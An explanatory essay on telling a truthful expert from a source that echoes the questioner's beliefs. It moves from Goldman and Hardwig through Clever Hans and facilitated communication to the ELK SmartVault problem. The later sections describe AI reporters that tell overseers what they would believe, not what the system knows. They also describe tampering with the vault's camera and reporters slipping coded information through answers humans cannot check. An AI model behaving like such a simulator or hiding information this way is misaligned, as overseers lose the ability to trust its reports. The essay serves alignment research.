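# How a novice can tell a truthful expert from one who models the novice's beliefs

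## The novice's problem and two kinds of source

People who cannot judge a question for themselves usually ask someone who can, and then have to decide whether to believe the answer. In social epistemology, the study of how people come to know things through one another, philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. It has become a practical concern for researchers who oversee AI systems that know more than they do. A source can answer from its own knowledge or give whatever answer the questioner would have believed anyway, and the questioner may not be able to tell the difference.

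A driver hears a squeal whenever the car slows down, suspects the brake pads and goes to a garage. One mechanic takes the wheel off, measures the pads, finds them almost worn away and says so. Another mechanic never looks at the wheel, but works out from the driver's description of the noise that the driver suspects the brake pads, and blames them. Both mechanics give the same answer, and this time it is true.

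The mechanic who measured is a truthful expert, a source that knows more than the novice and answers with its own best judgement. A simulator, like the mechanic who listened, answers with what the novice believes, or would believe on the evidence the novice can see. The difference matters even when the pads are worn out, because the simulator would have blamed them anyway. The driver has therefore learned nothing about the car, and probably leaves surer than before.

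### From Plato's doctor to Goldman's novice

Plato raises this problem in *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether one person can test another's claim to knowledge. His example is a doctor. To test a doctor, one would have to ask about health and disease, then check whether the doctor's words are true and the doctor's actions right. Nobody can check either without knowing medicine, so only a doctor can tell a doctor from a pretender. Socrates is attacking a definition of temperance as knowledge of what one knows and does not know, but the argument about the doctor does not depend on that definition.

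Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes nearly the same problem with an everyday example. He may suspect that his doctor is incompetent, but he would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm or dismiss the suspicion. If he asks other physicians, he depends on them instead. Hardwig still thinks a layperson can be justified in deferring to an expert, because the layperson can have good reasons to think that the expert has done the necessary inquiry. In a 1991 paper, he called this kind of trust blind.

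Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, which set the terms for much of the later discussion, objects to the suggestion that a layperson has no rational grounds for trusting an expert. A novice usually lacks the expert's own reasons for a conclusion, but may still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones, or better ones than a rival has. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, describe this as a common reply to Hardwig. They also report Miller's rejoinder that scientists often announce discoveries on defective evidence, and that the people who hear them cannot tell these announcements from well-supported ones. The rejoinder shows that a listener can have the same evidence about two speakers even when only one of them has good support for a claim, though it doesn't show that indirect evidence is worthless.

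Goldman defines an expert in a domain as someone with an extensive fund of true beliefs about it and the skill to apply them to new questions. Knowing more than most people is not enough if everyone is badly wrong, so the definition includes a minimum level, which Goldman leaves vague. A novice either has no opinions in the domain or does not trust them enough to use them in judging experts. A novice of the second kind can still have a hunch, as the driver may about the brake pads, and a simulator needs only a hunch to work from.

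Goldman also divides an expert's statements into exoteric ones, which a novice can check from personal knowledge, and esoteric ones, which belong to the field of expertise and which the novice cannot check this way. The same statement may be esoteric from one position and exoteric from another. In Goldman's example, ordinary people in the year 2000 could only guess whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

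Goldman's novice faces two supposed experts who contradict each other, and has five possible kinds of evidence for choosing between them. The first is the arguments each expert gives and how they fare against the other's. The second is whether additional experts side with one or the other. The third is ratings by "meta-experts", people in a position to appraise experts, and Goldman counts degrees and professional licences as ratings of this sort. The fourth is an interest or bias that one expert has and the other lacks. The fifth is how often each expert has been right before, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence a novice can get.

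### What makes a simulator different

Goldman, who was not considering simulators, starts from a disagreement between two people, so the novice already knows that they cannot both be right. The driver who hears "brake pads" twice gets no such warning because the two answers agree.

A simulator also differs from the usual fraud. The charlatans Grundmann describes in *Experts* have an expert's reputation without the competence. They know nothing useful, so a hard enough question should expose them, as long as someone can check the answer. A simulator knows a good deal about the novice and may know the field as well. The mechanic who blamed the pads could be an excellent mechanic who has found that agreeing with customers is quicker.

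Another of Grundmann's cases is closer to a simulator. Max cannot do complex mathematics, but when someone asks him a question, he immediately gets the answer from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. His answers are almost always true. Grundmann argues that Max is still not an expert, and that definitions of expertise based only on the number and reliability of someone's true beliefs therefore fail. Grundmann prefers a definition that requires an expert to have more evidence than most people and more skill in reasoning from it. A simulator differs from Max in that it takes its answers from the person asking.

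Biased experts are a different case because the direction of their bias does not depend on the listener. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those paid for by drug companies. A reader can find out who paid for a report and discount it accordingly, whatever the reader already thought of the drug. A simulator's slant comes entirely from what the listener thinks, so there may be no outside interest to discover.

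A novice cannot identify simulators by their close attention to the listener, because good experts pay close attention too. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) draws on a philosophical tradition in which trustworthy testimony requires both competence and responsiveness to the audience's situation and needs. A doctor who doesn't know what the patient believes will explain the diagnosis badly. Modelling the listener becomes a problem only when that model determines the answer, and a patient cannot see whether it does.

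Simulators come in two forms, and evidence that exposes one may not expose the other. A belief-reading simulator infers what the questioner thinks now from wording, tone or direct statements. A belief-predicting simulator ignores the questioner's present opinion and computes what they would conclude from the evidence they can see. Suppose a second driver brings in the same car, convinced that the noise comes from a wheel bearing. The belief-reading mechanic now blames the bearing, and if the two drivers compare his answers, they will discover what he is doing. The belief-predicting mechanic works out what each driver would conclude from the noise, the warning light and a look through the wheel spokes. If they would both blame the pads, he tells them both that the pads are the cause.

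Belief prediction is the harder case and the one that worries AI researchers. The "human simulator" in the discussion that began with Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), *Eliciting latent knowledge*, is an example. The problem matters more as people put more of their questions to machines. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, extend Hardwig's point about dependence on experts to AI systems that gather, check and pass on knowledge. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adds that such systems lack the signs, such as hesitation and self-doubt, that help people notice when a human authority is failing. This seems truer of a program that classifies X-rays than of a chatbot, since chatbots often hedge. But a simulator would also hedge wherever the novice expected an honest source to hedge.

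### Where the answers come apart

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence helps to distinguish two hypotheses. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the evidence does not separate the hypotheses.

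Suppose the driver thinks it equally likely that a mechanic is truthful or belief-reading. Suppose also, with numbers made up for the purpose, that the driver's guesses about the car are right eight times in ten, that the truthful mechanic always finds the real fault, and that the belief-reading mechanic repeats the driver's guess 99 times in 100. Then:

- The truthful mechanic agrees with the driver with probability 0.8 and the belief-reading one with probability 0.99. The ratio is about 0.81, and agreement should lower the driver's confidence that the mechanic is truthful from 50% to about 45%.
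- The truthful mechanic disagrees with probability 0.2 and the belief-reading one with probability 0.01. The ratio is 20, and disagreement should raise the driver's confidence from 50% to about 95%.

A mechanic's agreement with the novice is very weak evidence, and it favors the mechanic who models the novice's beliefs over the truthful one. Disagreement looks like strong evidence of truthfulness, but only because the alternative considered was a mechanic who tells the novice what the novice already believes.

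The alternative could instead be a belief-predicting mechanic, who says what the driver would believe after looking at everything a driver can see. This example assumes that looking would correct one of the driver's two wrong guesses in ten, leave the other unchanged, and never make the driver abandon a right guess. The belief-predicting mechanic then contradicts the driver's first guess one time in ten, and the truthful mechanic does so two times in ten, so the ratio for disagreement falls from 20 to 2. If the driver then looks and agrees, the ratio is 1, because both mechanics would have said the same thing. Only the one case in ten where the truthful mechanic says something that the driver would reject even after looking can distinguish the two mechanics.

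In that case the mechanic might instead be incompetent, or might want to sell an expensive repair. A likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses put into it, and an answer that a simulator would never give might well come from an incompetent or dishonest mechanic. In a hundred visits, the truthful mechanic would seem wrong to the driver about ten times and the simulator never would, so a driver who chose between them on that count would choose the simulator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) makes the same point about training an AI on answers that people have marked. If the markers make even one mistake, the rule that fits all their marks is "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth".

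None of this depends on the invented numbers. For any question *q*, let *t*(*q*) be the true answer and *b*(*q*) the answer the novice believes, or would believe on the visible evidence. An expert who gets the question right says *t*(*q*), and a simulator says *b*(*q*). Their answers differ exactly when *b*(*q*) ≠ *t*(*q*), that is, when the novice is wrong or would be. Experts also make mistakes, so on some questions the novice will be right and the expert wrong. With a real expert, these should be rarer than questions on which the expert is right and the novice wrong, and they are no use as a test because the simulator does better on them.

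The novice can therefore separate the sources by marking their answers only on a question where *b*(*q*) is false. But a novice who knew that *b*(*q*) was false for a particular question would already have given up the belief. The driver can be certain of being wrong about two faults in ten without knowing which two. This problem applies only to a novice working alone, and only at the time of asking. An esoteric statement can become exoteric later, as the one about the eclipse will, and someone who already knows the answer can choose the question.

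### Honest answers and true answers

An answer is honest if the source judges it to be right, and true if it is right. If the careful mechanic measures the pads with a faulty gauge, the driver gets an honest answer that is false. The mechanic who never looked at the wheel gave a true answer that was not honest. Papers on AI generally use "truthful" for answers that are true and "honest" for answers that convey the source's own judgement, as Christiano and colleagues do when they write about getting models to give honest answers. A truthful expert, as defined above, is a knowledgeable source that is honest in this sense.

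Goldman and Hardwig also allow that an expert can be wrong. Goldman notes that interests can make even a sincere expert's opinions less accurate. Hardwig does not require an expert's opinions to be true, and says only that they are less likely to be mistaken than a layperson's.

A novice therefore can't prove that a source is simulating from a wrong answer, or that it is honest from a long run of right ones, particularly if the novice could have got them right too. Given time or help, a novice can sometimes check whether an answer was true. But a simulator's true answers on questions the novice understands are no reason to expect true answers on questions the novice would get wrong, which are the ones the novice needed an expert for.

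## Clever Hans: a horse that read its questioners

In 1904, visitors to a courtyard in northern Berlin could put questions to a horse named Hans and check nearly every answer on the spot. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had spent about four years teaching him much as one would a child. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot or moving his head. Asked for two-fifths plus a half, he tapped nine and then ten. He gave the factors of 28, told the time, spelled words by tapping the rows and columns of a table of letters, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), the English version of a 1907 German report, explains that he was reading his questioners.

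The visitors could do arithmetic, so they were not novices about the answers. They were novices about where the answers came from.

### An honest owner and a long record

Many sceptics suspected a trick, but von Osten was an unlikely fraud. He charged no admission and refused a vaudeville company's offer of 30,000 to 60,000 marks a month. He also let other people work with the horse, and Hans answered even when von Osten was away. The zoologist Schillings arrived in July 1904 as a sceptic, got correct answers himself and became a believer.

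In September a commission of thirteen men, among them a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to decide whether anyone was signalling to the horse on purpose. Different members watched different parts of von Osten, such as his eyes or his right hand, while the circus manager watched his behavior as a whole. They unanimously reported that they had seen no signal. They also ruled out unintentional signs of any "at present familiar" kind, but not unfamiliar ones. Many people took the statement to mean that Hans could think, a question the commission had not tried to answer.

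The commission was probably right that nobody was cheating, but an honest questioner can still give signals without knowing it. Stumpf later admitted that he had not expected the signals to be movements, because he could not believe that a horse would see what a circus manager missed.

Hans's public record was no better as evidence. Hans gave von Osten the right answer about nine times in ten, but von Osten normally knew the answer before he asked, so *b*(*q*) and *t*(*q*), in the notation used for the two mechanics, were the same. A horse that calculated and a horse that followed its questioner would have produced the same record, so the likelihood ratio stayed close to 1 however long the record grew.

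Hans was sometimes right when his questioner was wrong. On September 8, Count zu Castell, who thought it was the seventh, asked Hans for the date and got eight taps. Pfungst found records of only seven such cases, but thought they had done more than anything else for the horse's reputation. The belief-reading mechanic almost always repeated the driver's guess, but Hans often missed the number his questioner had in mind by one tap, usually because the questioner's attention slackened and the signal came late. Occasionally the questioner had a wrong number in mind and Hans's error happened to produce the right one. Pfungst was sure of this explanation in two of the seven cases and thought it very probable in two more. The records of the other three were too thin to judge. A simulator that makes small errors will produce a few such successes, and people remember them better than the ordinary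 mistakes.

Von Osten tried to mislead the horse by asking whether two times two was not five. Hans tapped four, and people cited this as proof that he thought for himself. But a person who says "five" while asking this still has "four" in mind. When Pfungst asked the question while concentrating on the five, Hans tapped five times. Pretending to hold a false belief therefore doesn't test a source that can detect what the questioner really believes.

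### Questions the questioner could not answer

Pfungst ran the main experiments under Stumpf's direction between October 13 and November 29, 1904, mostly in a tent in the courtyard. They centred on what we would now call a blind test, in which the questioner does not know the answer, or has a false belief about it, so the source cannot succeed by reading the questioner. Someone showed Hans a card without anyone present seeing its number, and the questioner asked him to tap the number. These trials alternated with trials in which the questioner had seen the card. If Hans had failed on the hidden cards because he was tired or the tent upset him, he should have failed on the others too.

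In one run von Osten asked the questions himself. Hans tapped 14 for a hidden 8, then 8 when von Osten knew the number. He tapped 8 for a hidden 4, then 4, and 17 for a hidden 10, then 10. Other tasks gave the same pattern:

| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know | Correct when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
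| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

For the addition task, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum.

When the card is hidden from the questioner, there is still a correct answer, but the questioner has no belief about it for the horse to follow. A horse that could read should do about as well as before, while one that depended on the questioner should do little better than guess. Suppose a reading horse would be wrong 2% of the time, as Hans was when the questioner knew the number, and a dependent horse would be wrong on 92% of hidden cards, as Hans was. Each of the roughly 45 wrong answers Hans gave on hidden cards is then 46 times as probable if he depended on the questioner as if he could read.

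Hans's wrong answers also varied with the person asking. When von Osten, who concentrated hard, did not know the answer himself, Hans nearly always tapped a very high number. Count zu Castell, who concentrated less, asked seventeen questions without knowing the answers, and Hans tapped 2, 3 or 4 times for thirteen of them.

Keeping the answer from the questioner was not always enough. When Pfungst tested Hans on the calendar, the horse gave the right weekday for four dates out of fourteen. His keeper was standing by and said he had known the weekday for those four. Most bystanders had no such influence. In another test, about twenty people knew the answers to 21 problems and only the questioner did not. Hans got two right. He attended mainly to the questioner, but might also follow someone who regularly worked with him or fed him.

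Von Osten's side already explained such failures by saying that Hans could tell when a questioner did not know the answer, and that he then lost respect for the questioner and played games. If so, a thinking horse would fail on hidden cards too, and the likelihood ratio would go back to about 1. An excuse like this can protect a simulator from any blind test. To answer it, the investigators had to make Hans fail when the questioner did know the answer, and preferably find out what cues he was using.

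### Finding the signal

Investigators first put large blinders on Hans to block his view of the questioner. He could still hear the question and knew that the questioner was standing beside him. When Hans certainly could not see the questioner, he got 6% of 35 answers right. When the questioner stepped forward into view, with the blinders still in place, Hans got 89% of 56 right. In another 11 trials, nobody could be sure whether he had seen the questioner, and he got 18% right.

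Keeping those doubtful trials separate turned out to be important. In an earlier series, von Osten had agreed only to smaller blinders, which Hans could sometimes see around. Hans was right in 24% of the 25 trials in which he clearly could not see the questioner, and in 72% of the 39 doubtful ones. Von Osten counted both groups as trials without sight, which gives a success rate of just over half and suggests that Hans did not need to see the questioner. A blind test that doesn't fully block the cues can be worse than no test, because people will cite it as a pass.

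Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly to see the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's tension eased and his head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst estimated that von Osten's head moved no more than a fifth of a millimetre. Pfungst had been making the same movement without knowing it, and found it hard to suppress even after he knew. He later took the horse's part in a laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people each thought of a number. All but two made the movements.

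To test whether the questioner's movements caused Hans's right answers or only accompanied them, Pfungst and his colleagues timed the questioner's jerk and the horse's response with stopwatches. The jerk came first in nearly all the trials with Pfungst and most of those with Schillings, but the results were much less clear for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. Making the movements deliberately gave stronger evidence. Just lowering the head, with the body upright, set Hans tapping in 29 of 30 trials. When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. A horse that could count but had lost respect for its questioner would have had no reason to tap 20.

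Pfungst thought the rewards had unintentionally taught Hans this habit. Von Osten gave him bread or carrots when he stopped at the number von Osten expected. The wooden pins, balls and spoken words used in the lessons kept changing, but the slight movement at the expected tap was always there. Because the reward depended on what von Osten believed the answer was, the horse learned to follow signs of that belief. Von Osten never accepted this explanation. When Hans first failed with blinders on, von Osten flew into a rage at him, but by the next day he believed in Hans as firmly as ever.

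### Two people, two pictures

Keeping the questioner ignorant can show that a source depends on the questioner, but it doesn't predict which wrong answer the source will give. Giving the questioner a false belief is more informative, because a source that models the questioner's beliefs should then repeat the false one. Pfungst and Stumpf did something similar when they stood beside Hans and thought of different numbers. In ten trials, Hans always tapped the number that Pfungst, whom he knew better, was thinking of.

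Researchers used this design in a much more serious case in the early 1990s. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand, arm or shoulder of a person who cannot speak while that person points to letters or types. Parents and professionals saw people with severe disabilities type fluent sentences. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* recounts that some of the messages were allegations of sexual abuse, so courts had to deal with them too, and it mattered a great deal who was writing them.

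Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An experimental assessment of facilitated communication*, tested the 12 most competent users of the method in an institutional autism program, with 9 facilitators. They showed the users pictures of familiar objects and asked them to type the names. In some trials the facilitator could not see the picture, and in others the user typed without physical help. In a third set, the researchers used a screen to show the user and the facilitator each a picture that the other could not see. The two pictures were sometimes the same and sometimes different.

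When the pictures differed, the pairs typed correct names only for the facilitator's picture. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a detailed account by an opponent of the method, counts 180 trials without a clearly correct answer to the user's own picture. That count presumably excludes the trials with matching pictures, in which the pairs did succeed, according to *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* by Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi. In another 1993 study, Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues kept the questions put to 21 people with autism from their facilitators. None showed unexpected literacy, even after 20 hours of training.

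Defenders of the method object that autistic people may have trouble finding words, especially under the pressure of a test. That could explain silence or a wrong word, but not why the wrong word named a picture that only the facilitator had seen. The facilitators in the study by Wheeler and colleagues believed in the method, and the study began with the expectation of confirming it. As with Hans's questioners, their sincerity did not prevent them from supplying the answers. Saloviita and colleagues cite reports that facilitators appear to be genuinely unaware that they are producing the messages, and are surprised by the evidence.

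Hans responded to a movement he noticed, whereas the facilitators unknowingly produced the words themselves. The different-pictures test works in both cases, because the answer follows the helper's belief either way. A listener therefore learns only what the helper thinks.

### Dogs whose handlers expect a scent

A dog that searches for drugs or explosives also works with a handler who may have expectations. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* describes two errors this can cause: the handler may unintentionally cue the dog to alert, or may report an alert the dog has not given. In 2011, Lit and colleagues led handlers to expect target scents in search areas that contained no drugs or explosives, and told them that in some areas a paper marker showed the scent's location. Every alert was therefore false. The handlers still reported many alerts, and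 in the areas with markers they reported more at the marker than elsewhere.

Because the handlers reported the alerts, this result does not show whether the dogs followed a cue or the handlers saw alerts that never happened. The second is quite possible, since handlers quoted in *Insights from the field* say that canine responses are sometimes subtle or ambiguous and require judgement calls. The distinction matters for conclusions about the dogs, but it matters less to a driver whose car police search because of an alert, since the handler's expectation shaped the report either way.

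A more serious limitation is that the dogs had nothing to find, so the experiment measured only false alerts, and only among handlers whom the researchers had deliberately misled. How reliable an alert is also depends on how often a team alerts when the scent is present. The experiment shows that a handler's belief can influence the result, but not how much to trust an alert in ordinary work.

### A source that would pass

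Blind tests catch a simulator that reads the questioner's beliefs, but not one that predicts what the questioner would believe. For example, a hypothetical second horse could tap whatever number its questioner would read on a card. If the card shows 8, this horse taps 8 even when the questioner has not seen it. It would ignore head movements, so blinders would not hinder it as long as it could see the card.

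Pfungst did not need to distinguish a horse that read the cards from one that worked out what a person would read on them, because either horse could read, and he wanted to know whether Hans could. With a human expert, or an AI system that can compute a human's conclusion, we may already know that the source has the ability and need to find out whether it uses that ability to give its own answer. The cards could test this only if people misread one of them, such as an 8 so badly smudged that everyone takes it for a 3, and the tester knew that it was an 8.

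## The SmartVault: two reporters with the same training record

The SmartVault, like the horse that taps whatever people would read on a card, is a thought experiment. Christiano and colleagues devised it in 2021 at the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. The source is a machine-learning system that the questioners train themselves. They choose the questions, mark the answers and can inspect every number inside the system, so they can examine it more closely than a driver can examine a mechanic. Even so, they cannot tell from a perfect training record whether they have trained a truthful expert or a simulator.

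### A diamond, a predictor and a reporter

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machines, so an AI system does it. The system uses a predictor, a trained model that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. The system searches many sequences for one whose predicted video people would judge to be good.

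People can follow some of these plans, but many are far too complicated. One plan might stop a burglar, while another might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted videos would look equally good. A search that judges plans only by how good their videos look could choose either one.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible, but they don't want the owner to depend on winning an arms race against the security system. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") describes an extreme way to lose that race. The AI covertly builds many tiny machines, which take apart the objects in the room and replace them with fakes. If someone broke an egg to see whether it was real, the machines would imitate the crack and quickly make a yolk.

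The owner could instead ask the system what is going on. Suppose the predictor correctly foresees that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has put a screen in front of it. Its computation must then take the screen into account, and in this sense the predictor "knows" about the screen. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but in the clear cases some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact and improves the predictions. This knowledge is latent, meaning hidden from the person asking. To extract it, they add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

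Developers need labeled answers to train the reporter, and people can label an answer only if they are sure what happened. The developers would therefore let a weak AI run the vault during training, so that any tampering would be crude enough for people to see. They would adjust the reporter until its answers matched the human labels, and hope that it would also answer honestly about plans nobody could understand.

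### Translating the predictor or simulating the human

To see what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues imagine that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities for the second depend on the first. Once some variables have known values, such as the frames of a video, one can calculate probabilities for all the others. Real networks and real people are much messier, but a training method that is supposed to work whatever the predictor looks like inside has to work for this simple predictor too.

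The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net may have no such variable and might instead have one for what is at each point in space. A direct translator finds the diamond among those points and sets the human's variable to match. If a thief has put up a screen and left with the diamond, no point in the room contains a diamond, and the direct translator answers that it is gone.

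A human simulator doesn't use those points. It takes only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted rest of the video, and calculates what a person who saw all this would believe. With the screen in place, that person would believe the diamond was safe, so the simulator answers that it is.

In the notation used for the mechanics, the translator gives the predictor's best estimate of *t*(*q*) and the simulator gives *b*(*q*). These answers match on every training question because the developers included only questions that people could be sure of answering correctly. This selection makes the marks reliable, but it also removes every question that could have distinguished the two reporters.

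Christiano and colleagues argue only that training might find the simulator, since neither reporter makes any errors in training. The simulator is also arguably the natural solution, because the marks did come from people watching videos and drawing conclusions.

### Eighty easy programs and twenty hard ones

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler example, in which an AI learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer programs are correct. We can use made-up numbers to show what we can and cannot learn from the labels.

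An engineer has 100 programs. Eighty are easy, and the engineer labels all of them correctly. The other 20 contain subtler code, and the engineer would mislabel 10 of them. The developers train only on the easy 80. In this example, a truthful reporter always recognises whether a program works, and a simulator always predicts the engineer's label.

| Programs and standard | Truthful reporter | Simulator |
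|---|---|---|
| 80 easy, all labels right | 80 | 80 |
| 80 easy, 2 labels wrong in a learnable way | 78 | 80 |
| 20 hard, by the engineer's labels | 10 | 20 |
| 20 hard, by the truth | 20 | 10 |

If all the labels are correct, both reporters score 80 out of 80 and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Adding another 800 easy programs would not change the ratio. The reporters differ only on the 10 programs that the engineer would get wrong. If the engineer marked those too, the truthful reporter would lose all 10 points.

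A reporter could get a perfect score on the 80 easy programs and still answer "correct" or "incorrect" for the 20 hard ones in any of over a million ways (2 to the power of 20). The truthful reporter and the simulator deserve attention because each follows a rule that fits the 80 by more than coincidence, so training could plausibly arrive at either.

The truthful reporter does worse in the second row of the table. Suppose the engineer always overlooks one kind of fault, such as a loop that stops one step too early, and two of the 80 programs have it. The simulator reproduces the engineer's two wrong labels and scores 80, while the truthful reporter scores 78, so training that rewards agreement with the labels now favours the simulator.

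The reporters' scores differ because the simulator can learn these mistakes. If the engineer had mislabeled two programs at random, nobody could predict which two. The best prediction for each program would still be the right label, and both reporters would score 78.

### Harder questions for the simulator

The obvious remedy is to include some of the 10 programs, with correct labels. The engineer cannot pick them out, but a colleague could write programs with hidden bugs and label them truthfully. In the vault, a trusted person would operate the machinery, try to fool other people watching the video, and then report what really happened. In both cases, the person who sets up the example knows the right answer, just as the tester knows the number on the smudged card.

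A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer repeats the observer's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues imagine a hundred flaws in the camera's software that a person could find by looking. The operator exploits flaw 9, but an observer happens to check only flaws 12, 17 and 90, notices nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that copies this observer gives the same wrong answer.

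A better simulator would check for all one hundred. It would draw the best conclusion anyone could reach with human concepts and catch every trick a human operator could devise. It would also give the same answers as the translator throughout training. Their answers would differ only when the AI running the vault used a trick no human could have thought of, perhaps one based on an effect in transistors that physicists haven't discovered.

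AI assistants could push this limit back by teaching people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that they could always remove it. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network by many small adjustments that reduce its errors, might find useful knowledge with far fewer resources than any process that explains the knowledge to people. If so, even the best-informed human marker would lack some of the predictor's knowledge, at least when the developer can't put far more resources into explanation than into training.

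### Penalties and the reporters that escape them

If both reporters give the same answers in training, developers could try to favour the translator by penalising a feature that only simulators have. Penalising complexity looks promising, because a simulator needs a model of everything a person believes about the world, while a translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to the human's.

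But the size of the dictionary depends on the predictor. If a predictor describes the world in terms of atoms or fields, the dictionary may need a very long definition to work out how many people are in a room. The human's beliefs do not get more complicated when the predictor does, so for a large enough predictor the simulator is the simpler reporter. Most of the later counterexamples rest on this assumption.

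In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways around the problem. According to its *ELK prize results*, the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample the center had already published. The center then described new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

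One family of proposals rewarded reporters for being sensitive to what was happening in the world. Suppose two situations produce the same video, but the diamond is safe in one and has been stolen behind a screen in the other. A translator gives different answers in the two situations, while a simulator gives the same answer, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But a simulator can earn that reward by using the internal state to pick at random among the stories a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers then vary a great deal without tracking the diamond.

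Random answers are not much use, which suggested rewarding usefulness instead. A second AI would use the reporter's answers for a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter would score well if the second AI did. This fails if the reporter can pass information in code, for instance by varying its wording. Developers could allow only a few fixed answers and require the reporter's answers to be consistent with one another, but the reporter could still send its code through answers about facts that the human cannot check. For example, if the human doesn't know what is happening on the dark side of the moon, the reporter can give whichever answer suits the code.

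That channel is easy to close because nobody needs to ask a vault about the moon. But the human can't check for invisible tampering either, and that is what the owner wants to ask about. The center considered it a substantial extra assumption that a workable code of this kind exists, and gave prizes to proposals that would fail only if such a code existed.

The proposal to require continuity starts from a series of thefts. A robber takes one second to put a screen in front of the camera, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames and the video shows nothing odd. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same event, but a simulator reports the first nine thefts and then says the diamond is safe, while a translator reports all ten. Developers could penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state has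 hardly changed.

The difficulty is measuring how much has changed. A predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences, where adding the word "not" to one sentence barely alters the list but could describe a very different world. An honest reporter's answers would then have to change sharply, and it would be penalized for that. Even in a predictor that stores positions and speeds, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put the ball somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

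Other entrants wanted the reporter to depend on fewer activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes. A simulator has to predict what the video will show, while a translator needs only the events that cause the video. If the reporter can use only a few activations, perhaps it will use the ones about the diamond.

Sometimes, though, the human's belief is settled before the truth is. A robber might first rig the camera to show a safe diamond forever, then take the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter that stops reading as soon as it has an answer can therefore stop sooner if it reports the owner's belief than if it reports the truth. Developers could instead fix in advance which activations the reporter may read, but the predictor may not store a given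 fact in the same place each time. They could also let the reporter read a random selection, but if simulation needs fewer activations than translation, nearly every selection large enough for a translator will also be large enough for a simulator.

Another proposal is to train a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, and make only a small change to the reporter each time. This resembles a hope, which the center finds common among machine-learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest while it is simple will stay honest as it grows. The proposal might fail when a predictor acquires a new way of predicting alongside its old one. To stay honest, the reporter would have to start translating the new part all at once, and simulating the human for that part could be a smaller change. The reporter would then translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate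 the human about the rest.

All of these are arguments that a failure is possible. The center was looking for a method that works in the worst case, so one conceivable failure, however contrived, was enough to reject a proposal. That standard is reasonable for a system that might one day be much more capable than its overseers, but it gives no estimate of how often ordinary training produces simulators. The counterexamples also differ in strength. Christiano and colleagues considered limits on computing time more promising than most other penalties, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

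### When honest answers are true ones

Friedl and colleagues prove theorems instead of searching for counterexamples. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two special kinds of variable, decisions and utilities. The decision here is the AI's answer, and the arrows into it show what the AI can observe when it answers. The utility is the score that training rewards, and the arrows into it show what the score depends on.

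In the diagram for the programs, the AI's answer and the engineer's verdict both have arrows into the score, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Whether the program works can affect the score only through the engineer's verdict, so a fault the engineer cannot see makes no difference to the score.

Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value the AI considers most probable, given what it observes. They use football referees to show two ways such an answer can be false. One referee rightly trusts linesmen who are 99% accurate, but lacks the information to notice their mistakes. Another has perfect linesmen but a bad model of the world. He believes that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report.

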